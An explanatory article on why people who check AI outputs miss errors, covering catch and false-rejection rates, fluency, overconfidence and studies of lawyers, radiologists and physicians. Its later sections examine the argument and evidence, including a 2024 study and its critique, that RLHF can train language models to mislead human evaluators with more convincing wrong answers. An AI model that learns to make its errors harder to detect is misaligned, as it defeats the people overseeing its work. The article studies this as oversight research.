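# How people checking AI outputs go wrong: overconfidence, premature closure and shared heuristics

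## What it means to check an AI output, and how a verdict can be wrong

Checking an AI output means reading something an AI system has produced and deciding whether to accept or reject it. Lawyers do this with draft briefs, doctors with clinical notes, programmers with suggested code and editors with research summaries. They have to because large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) sometimes state false things in the same confident tone as true ones. The invented parts are called "hallucinations". The person reading the draft is often the last one who could stop a mistake before it reaches a judge, a patient or the public.

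People who check AI outputs miss many of the mistakes in them. Psychologists have studied three habits that help explain why. Checkers are surer of their verdicts than they should be (overconfidence), they stop looking before they find the error (premature closure), and different checkers rely on the same misleading rule of thumb (shared heuristics). All three lead to wrong verdicts. Defining a wrong verdict exactly takes some arithmetic, because a checker can be right 92% of the time and still miss most of the errors.

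### Who checks, and what has got past them

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two kinds of people who usually check AI outputs. Domain experts know the subject well enough to judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts are trained to spot AI failures. A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted note is a domain expert. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, says clinicians who use AI are moving from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The clinician accepts, rejects or revises a drafted diagnosis or patient message instead of writing it from scratch, and is the "final filter" on it. AHRQ adds that this arrangement assumes people review well and consistently, which is not always true.

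Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for an emergency motion containing invented citations. The firm had policies on AI and compulsory training. In a letter reprinted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026), it said that its lawyers had not followed the AI policies on this occasion and that a separate review of the citations had missed the false ones. The motion and its accompanying papers needed roughly 40 corrections, some of them for ordinary human errors. Boies Schiller Flexner, another law firm in the case, noticed the errors, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

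The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, also cited two cases that do not exist while opposing two appeals against extradition to Romania. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that the citations passed from the CPS's grounds of opposition into a second document, which junior counsel drafted, and that nobody spotted them at the permission stage of the appeal. The CPS thought AI had probably produced the citations. According to Rowe, in *CPS caught citing 'non-existent' cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, it said the "critical failing" was that the reviewing lawyer had not properly checked the document before filing it.

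Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, came out in May 2026 with fabricated and misattributed quotations. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, during which editors and proofreaders challenged citations. The AI errors they found were web addresses that led nowhere, false document identifiers and quotes without a source, but some of the errors that read cleanly survived. Rosenbaum eventually counted 26 quotations that did not hold up. The problems started to come to light only when a *New York Times* reporter asked about one of them, five days after publication.

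Outsiders caught the errors in the motion and the book, but nobody can count on that. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear in an Adversary's Brief* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, a US appeal in which a lawyer cited two non-existent cases. The lawyers on the other side missed them too, and the court criticised both sides. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases involving AI errors, which Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* puts at more than 1,400 in three years. That figure includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it cannot give a rate. Calculating a rate requires a batch of outputs and the correct answer for every one of them.

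### Four outcomes, and the rates built on them

Here, an *output* is any piece of AI-written material that a person accepts or rejects on its own. That person is the *checker*, and the decision is the *verdict*. *Ground truth* is the correct verdict, which someone must establish independently of the checker. For a legal citation, that means searching the law reports. For a quotation, it may mean messaging the speaker. Rosenbaum did this to confirm the journalist Kara Swisher's words for the new edition, after the first edition attributed to her a line she never said.

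Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that a language model's output can be partly correct or subjective. A brief with thirty sound citations and one invented one is neither right nor wrong as a whole, and the practical answer is to treat each citation as a separate output. Matters of taste have no ground truth, so error rates do not apply to them.

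*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a *signal detection* task, a term from the psychology of perception for deciding whether a faint cue is present. An output is either correct or wrong, and the checker either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. The checker is right to reject a wrong output (a catch) or accept a correct one (a correct acceptance). The two possible errors are accepting a wrong output (a *false acceptance*) and rejecting a correct one (a *false rejection*).

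False rejections waste good work, but they get less attention because they don't make the news. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) traces them to people who have too little trust in the system or too much confidence in their own abilities. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word *underreliance* for ignoring good outputs and *overreliance* for accepting bad ones. Past research has often measured the two separately, and a worked example shows why that makes sense.

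Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The checker rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 20 of the correct ones, and accepts everything else.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects | 40 (catches) | 20 (false rejections) | 60 |
| Checker accepts | 60 (false acceptances) | 880 (correct acceptances) | 940 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

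The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, here 40 of 100, or 40%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, 60%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct outputs it rejects, 20 of 900, or 2.2%. Whoever receives the accepted outputs will care most about the *residual error rate*, the share of them that are wrong, which is 60 of 940, or 6.4%.

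The checker caught 40 errors and correctly accepted 880 outputs, so 92% of the verdicts were right. Someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without reading them would have scored 90%, because 900 were correct to begin with. Checking therefore raised the share of right verdicts by only two percentage points. It helped the recipient more, cutting the share of wrong outputs they receive from 10% to 6.4%.

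Next, let the AI system improve until only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, and keep the checker exactly as good as before.

| | 100 of 1,000 wrong | 10 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | 40 | 4 |
| False acceptances | 60 | 6 |
| False rejections | 20 | 22 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 40% |
| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Residual error rate | 6.4% | 0.6% |
| Right verdicts | 92% | 97.2% |
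| Right verdicts from accepting everything unread | 90% | 99% |

The residual error rate has fallen to about a tenth of what it was, but not because of the checker. The share of right verdicts has also risen, but it is no longer a sensible way to score checkers, because someone who accepts every output without reading it would now score higher than the checker. Of the checker's 26 rejections, 22 are mistakes.

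If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, the residual error rate is *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)). The checker gives more right verdicts than accepting every output would only if catches outnumber false rejections, that is, if *pc* is larger than (1 − *p*)*f*. For this checker, the break-even point is about 53 wrong outputs in 1,000.

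Checking is still useful when errors are rare. A false rejection may take ten minutes with a legal database to resolve, while a false acceptance led Sullivan & Cromwell to apologize publicly. But anyone judging a checker should ask for both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, and be suspicious of a single accuracy figure.

It was also generous to assume that the checker's performance stays constant. AHRQ warns of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. Clinicians who rarely see an error may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. If the catch rate in the second batch dropped from 40% to 20%, the residual error rate would rise from 0.6% to 0.8%, a change hardly anyone would notice.

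### A failed check and no check at all

A catch rate of 40% can mean that the checking was weak or that much of it was skipped. A checker might examine every output and recognise 40% of the errors, or examine half of the outputs, recognise 80% of the errors in that half, and accept the rest without checking them.

A common reason people don't check an AI output is *automation bias*, the habit of deferring to a machine instead of looking and thinking for oneself. AHRQ associates it particularly with time pressure and heavy workloads, which AI tools are supposed to relieve. One journalist who published invented quotations said in a statement printed by Columbia Journalism Review that they had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, "trusting they were accurate". Similarly, a law clerk in a federal court in Mississippi used an AI tool, and the court issued a restraining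 order that contained a non-existent precedent and declarations from fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the court conceded the draft should never have reached the docket. In October 2026 an appeals court took the judge off the case.

Rosenbaum's failure was different. Futurism's *Man Humiliated by His AI Use Says He Just Can't Quit* quotes him telling an interviewer, "We look at it, it looks right," and he insisted that double-checking had followed. Sullivan & Cromwell failed in both ways. Its lawyers did not follow policies requiring them to verify everything, and the citation review then missed the fabrications.

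People can also defer to a machine after making their own judgment. Scientific American describes a simulated drone-warfare experiment in which participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants, mostly accurately at first. A robot then gave feedback that was in fact random, and participants changed their answers in most of the cases where it disagreed.

The remedy depends on the kind of failure. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, chiefly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Closer supervision might well help those workers, but it would probably do much less for an editor who reads a smooth sentence carefully and still misses the error in it.

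### The bat and the ball

A puzzle shows how a careful reader can end up in that position. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00 and the two together cost 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, so *x* is 0.05. The answer that first comes to mind, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20.

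Suppose an AI system answers the bat-and-ball problem with 10 cents and explains smoothly that the two items cost $1.10 together, the bat accounts for the dollar, and taking that away leaves 10 cents for the ball. The explanation misreads "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1". A checker who accepts the answer has made a false acceptance. Adding $1.10 for the bat to $0.10 for the ball would have exposed the error, because the total is $1.20, but nothing in the explanation prompts the checker to do that addition.

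The puzzle is the classic item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions that each have an intuitive wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, says an AI system that gives the intuitive answer is wrong "in a way that feels right". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven questions of this type to test how people respond to such answers. In their first study, 238 participants could consult a chatbot while they worked, and another 121 had no help. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer on some questions and the intuitive wrong one on others, always with a short rationale, so its accuracy did not depend on the model's own ability.

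Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time if it was wrong and 92.7% of the time if it was correct. If we treat each decision to follow or reject the answer as a check, participants had a catch rate of about 20% and a false rejection rate of about 7%.

The comparison is loose because these people were solving puzzles, not reviewing drafts, and they chose when to ask. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a count of acceptances includes both people who defer and people who simply agree. Some would have made the same mistake unaided, since the group without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the questions right. Still, accuracy fell to 31.5% on the questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, so the chatbot did cause additional errors.

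Shaw and Nave call their finding "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer without critically evaluating it. If that is right, most of these cases involved no check at all. The follow rates alone cannot establish this, because people can also follow a wrong answer after thinking about it and finding it convincing. Participants also overrode wrong answers nearly three times as often as correct ones, so at least some of them were checking.

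## Why wrong answers can look right: plausibility and fluency

A statement is *plausible* to a checker when it fits what the checker already believes, and *fluent* when the checker can read and understand it with little effort. Ten cents is a plausible price for the ball, and the explanation that leads there is fluent. A statement can have one property without the other, and neither makes it true. "Earth has more trees than the Milky Way has stars" is fluent, but most people find it implausible, even though it is true on the usual estimates. An instruction to take a tablet with food, printed on a smudged leaflet, is plausible but hard to read.

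Plausibility depends on who is reading. An invented precedent can get past a lawyer because it names a real court and describes the sort of decision that court makes, while a layperson would have no opinion on it. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, which reviews what shapes judgments of truth, notes that people favour statements that agree with their existing beliefs. This is sensible when the beliefs are sound, but it doesn't help a checker catch an error that matches their own mistaken belief.

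Persuasion differs from plausibility and fluency because it involves an aim. An advocate chooses words to convince a listener, and those words may be true. An AI answer can be wrong, plausible and fluent without anyone having tried to convince anybody of it. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word of a text, and *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rewards coherence over accuracy.

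Oliveira and colleagues also watched people judge such writing. Their evaluators scored answers from several chatbots over three rounds, and often did not distinguish qualities that the scoring forms listed separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The study is largely interpretive, and both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds, so it is better evidence of how checkers make mistakes than of how often they make them.

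### Why ease of reading is usually a fair cue

Psychologists call the ease of taking something in "processing fluency". Schwarz (2023) writes that people are more likely to accept a statement as true when it is easy to process, even if the ease comes from something incidental. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz had participants read true and false factual statements, some in black on white and some in yellow on white. Participants judged the yellow statements true at about the rate expected by chance, but judged the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were actually true.

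Fluency in general is a sensible reason to believe a statement, even though ink colour is not. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that fluency is a reliable cue as long as most of the statements a person has met are true. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so a statement that is easy to process is more likely to be one the reader has met before. If most of the statements the reader has met were true, this one probably is too.

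Written work offers a second reason, because people who don't understand a subject tend to write about it badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human author writes 1,000 passages, of which 100 are wrong, and that 80% of the correct passages read smoothly but only 40% of the wrong ones do. The smooth passages would include 720 correct and 40 wrong, so about 5% of them would be wrong. The halting passages would include 180 correct and 60 wrong, so 25% of them would be wrong. An editor who rechecked only the halting passages would reread about a quarter of the material and could catch up to 60% of the errors.

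Now let an AI system write the 1,000 passages, with 95% of them reading smoothly whether they are right or wrong. The smooth pile is 10% wrong and so is the halting pile. The editor's habit now leads to 50 passages containing five errors. In Bayes' terms, the odds that a smooth passage is correct equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

(share of correct passages that read smoothly) / (share of wrong passages that read smoothly).

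That ratio is 2 for the human author but 1 for the AI system, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. The editor is still using the same rule on material where it no longer works.

*The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* suggests that checkers might unlearn the habit of trusting fluent answers, since it argues that people interpret fluency according to how reliable a cue it has been in their experience. But checkers would need to find out which answers were wrong. A checker who accepts a wrong answer and never finds out will keep counting it as another fluent answer that was right.

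### Length and tone

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate how likely a language model's answer was to be correct. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice exam questions or trivia, with an answer and an explanation written by one of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o). The researchers chose questions on which the models' internal certainty varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

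The participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about which answers to doubt that the explanations did not convey.

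In a second experiment the researchers varied the explanations' assertiveness and length. Some opened with "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (34 words), and some gave only the answer and the expression of certainty, in about nine words. Participants' confidence in the answer rose with each step up in assertiveness or length, but longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word ones, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between the two.

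Tone can help people judge an answer when it reflects how certain the model is. Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers that sounded unsure when the model's internal certainty was low and sure when it was high. In those ratings, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models. This was a simulation using existing data, so no participant saw a system whose tone consistently matched its certainty.

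These participants had little besides style to judge by. Most lacked expertise in the exam subjects, and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. When they overrode a model on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A checker who knows the field or can open the cited source has better evidence, but may not use it.

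### Explanations, and what radiologists did with them

Explanations have been a disappointing aid to people checking AI answers, even though they should expose the flaw in the reasoning behind a wrong one. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

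Wrong answers that look right can mislead experts too, but the form of the explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice, with its mistakes left in, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

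| Format of the advice | Mean length | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists who followed a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 25.0–30.6% | 81.2–90.1% |
| Ranked list of five | 209 words | 63.3–80.0% | 75.0–87.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 30.4% | 90.8–94.0% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct, and for the list, "followed" means giving the diagnosis at the top. Radiologists followed wrong advice more than twice as often when it came as a list than when it came with step-by-step reasoning. The two formats were about equally long, so length alone does not explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility, whereas step-by-step reasoning lets them see where it fails. The step-by-step group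 also diagnosed most accurately, 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI. Radiologists given either of the other formats were not clearly more accurate than those working without AI.

The first half of that suggestion is more convincing than the second. Radiologists who got a bare diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who also got the reasoning, so the reasoning does not seem to have helped them catch errors. Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which would be surprising if they were checking the steps.

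The comparison also rests on few errors, and these differed between formats. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it produced a list. When Spitzer and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. They argue, fairly, that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, but the cause of the advantage remains unclear.

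*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not undo the harm from its biased answers. Physicians gave an initial answer, answered again after seeing the model's output, and answered a third time after seeing its reasoning. The estimates are very imprecise, but the study offers little evidence that displaying a model's reasoning helps checkers catch more errors.

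### Doctors who received wrong advice

Doctors might resist wrong answers if they were taught how these systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

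Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with clean advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were also less accurate with flawed advice, at 76.1% compared with 90.5%. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained flawed advice. If the flawed advice did not affect scores on the three clean cases, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the other three was about 28 points.

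NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so a difference in use does not explain the result. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

NEJM Clinician calls the danger a "fluency trap", but the trial did not test the effect of fluency. Both groups read recommendations in polished prose, and only the correctness of the recommendations differed. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes doctors defer more, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

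The same review describes an experiment in which wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy with hardly any language involved. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories on a standard scale, believing the suggestions came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Fluent prose cannot explain much of this drop. It may add to people's deference, as the experiment on length and tone suggests, but people also defer to machines without it.

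### The selection argument

So far, errors that read well have been a side effect of machines that write well. There is an argument that training makes matters worse by favouring the particular errors that people miss. It goes like this:

1. People approve answers that look right to them, including some that are wrong.
2. Developers train language models on that approval.
3. Training makes whatever earns approval more common.
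4. So, among a model's errors, training raises the share that people miss.

The first premise holds for any checker who sometimes accepts wrong answers, which on the evidence above includes everybody. The second describes *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict those judgments, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If raters reward a confident fabrication, the reward model probably will too. The second premise is only partly true of most systems, though, because developers can also reward things that a program can verify, such as whether code passes tests.

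The argument can go two ways at the third premise, because a model's answers can earn more approval by being right more often or by containing errors that are harder to notice. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. The checker catches all the obvious errors, misses all the subtle ones, and never rejects a correct output.

| | Before training | Training removes obvious errors | Training turns obvious errors into subtle ones |
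|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Residual error rate | 4.3% | 4.0% | 9.1% |

The conclusion is true in both of the right-hand columns, where the catch rate falls sharply. In the middle column, though, nobody is worse off, because the model makes fewer mistakes and the same 40 get through. Training has done harm only in the last column. We can therefore conclude little from a falling catch rate alone. We also need to know whether the model became more accurate, and whether its wrong answers to the same questions became more convincing.

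### A test from 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people check outputs that small models produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The models had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are now long out of date.

For question answering, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes and could consult the passage. For programming, 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Both groups were paid more for correct verdicts. The researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in training, including some who agreed blindly with the model.

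The training signal also differed. One reward model for question answering imitated human verdicts on the same task, while another learned from the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts nearly as well as the evaluators matched one another.

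| Task and training signal | False acceptance rate before RLHF | False acceptance rate after RLHF | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Question answering, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

After training, evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but correctness barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in those rates cannot come from easy errors dropping out of the sample. This rise falls in the harmful column of the earlier table. The evaluators put in at least as much effort on the trained model's answers. In question answering they used their full three minutes for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer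 on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more relevant. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. This happened less after training.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer self-contained parts and more tangled logic. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on tests instead, and wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test. Selection may favour fluent errors when checkers judge by reading, but when they judge by testing it apparently favours errors that their tests miss.

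When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, correctness improved and the false acceptance rate rose much less. This is what one would expect from the selection argument without its second premise.

The three-minute limit matters a good deal because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people need around 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had time to search for a supporting line and do little more. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and did not vary the evaluators' ability. Their percentages are not estimates of what people miss in the output of 2026's models.

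### Criticism and a partial replication

The training has a more serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the work and found that its code cut the passages off early. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the question-answering examples no longer contained enough text to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all. When the researchers reran the original setup with the general reward, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

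Without the passage, a reward model can only score how convincing an argument sounds, and the model answering the question can only guess. Accuracy had almost no room to improve, so the model could only raise its score by making its argument more convincing. Wen's team told critics that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long documents either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper does not mention it and presents the setup as standard practice.

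Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and a prompt asking it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer setup but cut the passages again, accuracy fell back to about chance. But they did not see the original pattern of reward rising while correctness fell, so the missing text cannot explain all of the difference between the two experiments.

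They did less work on programming. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and the programs had to fit within 384 tokens. That limit may have favoured dense code, and could partly explain the tangled logic that the evaluators could not follow.

Because the criticism concerns how the wrong answers came about, it does not affect the finding that 35 screened evaluators with money at stake accepted 65.1% of them. It does weaken the inference from that finding to ordinary RLHF, where the model and the reward model can usually see what the question is about. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so there is no false acceptance rate for the 28% of answers that were still wrong in their rerun.

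## Overconfidence: when checkers are surer than they are right

Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance whether the checker is certain or unsure. But an unsure checker can look the point up, ask a colleague or mark it as doubtful, while one who feels certain has no reason to do so.

### Calibration and resolution

A checker's *confidence* is the probability they report that their own verdict is right. With only two possible verdicts, 50% confidence means the checker is guessing. Checkers have good *calibration* when their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the verdicts they are 80% sure of are right. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which average confidence exceeds the share of verdicts that are right. *Resolution* is how well confidence separates a checker's right verdicts from their wrong ones.

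Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla check the same 100 outputs, and each gets 70 verdicts right. But Carla feels equally sure of every verdict.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts with higher confidence | 50 at 90%, of which 45 right | 50 at 95%, of which 45 right | 100 at 70%, of which 70 right |
| Verdicts with lower confidence | 50 at 50%, of which 25 right | 50 at 85%, of which 25 right | none |
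| Average confidence | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Resolution (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

We apply the AUC, which Steyvers and colleagues also used, to checkers' confidence in their own verdicts, counting ties as half. Anna and Ben are equally accurate and have the same resolution, but we can take only Anna's percentages at face value.

Suppose their employer has someone recheck every verdict given with less than 80% confidence. That covers 50 of Anna's verdicts, including 25 of her 30 mistakes. It covers none of Ben's and all 100 of Carla's, so all her work has to be redone. An employer who knew Ben's habits could raise his threshold to 90% and find as many of his mistakes as of Anna's. Carla's calibration is perfect, but no threshold would help with her verdicts.

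Like Ben, real people are often overconfident. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. On a curve fitted to these estimates, a novice who was 90% sure was right only about 65% of the time.

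The novices then practised with an AI system that was 94% accurate. Some saw cautious probabilities, some saw bolder ones, and some saw only its yes-or-no answers. When they later worked alone, only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. When they said they were 90% sure, they were now right about 77% of the time. They showed little sign of having become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they had probably learned mainly to state lower confidence.

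### What a checker can be too sure of

A lawyer who approves a brief with an invented precedent may have believed that the AI system rarely invents precedents, that they would notice a fake, that this precedent was real, or that they had looked hard enough to know. These are beliefs about the AI, the checker's skill, the verdict and the search, and people can hold one without the others. For example, somebody who distrusts chatbots in general can still be certain that one answer is right.

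Different kinds of overconfidence lead to different mistakes. Checkers who trust the AI too much accept wrong answers. A lawyer who trusts their own skill too much can also accept a wrong answer, by skipping the legal database, or can overrule a correct one. Checkers who are too sure they have looked enough end the search early, and people tend to stop looking once they feel confident in a verdict.

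Researchers can test people's trust in an AI directly by controlling how good it is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then tested whether it could persuade participants on the fifth.

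When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the chatbot that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's record made no difference, even after four conversations. Participants generally trusted the chatbot until they saw evidence of its errors. In a separate experiment, they sided with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65%.

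A checker at work usually resembles the participants without feedback, since many false acceptances never come to light.

### More confident with an unreliable chatbot

In three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in all, participants mostly followed a chatbot's wrong answers to puzzles like the bat and the ball. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised participants' overall confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to see more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

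Some of that rise in confidence was justified, because average accuracy also rose, from 45.8% to about 51%. The chatbot's right answers helped participants more than its wrong answers hurt them. If we read the confidence scale as a probability, participants were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it, so most of the overconfidence was there without AI.

The third experiment asked participants for their confidence after every answer, so wrong answers can be examined separately. Confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% on a single question without it. Confidence did not differ significantly between questions on which the chatbot was set to be right and those on which it was set to be wrong, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 37.7%. Participants were therefore overconfident by about 8 percentage points when the chatbot was right and about 44 when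 it was wrong.

These participants were more likely to be right when they were more confident, but the difference was far smaller than their confidence ratings implied. Each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right. For a perfectly calibrated person, the odds rise by half between 50% and 60% confidence and more than double between 80% and 90%.

Half of the people in this experiment earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, the share of the chatbot's wrong answers they overrode rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Their confidence did not change reliably. Because the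 same people received both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which caused the improvement.

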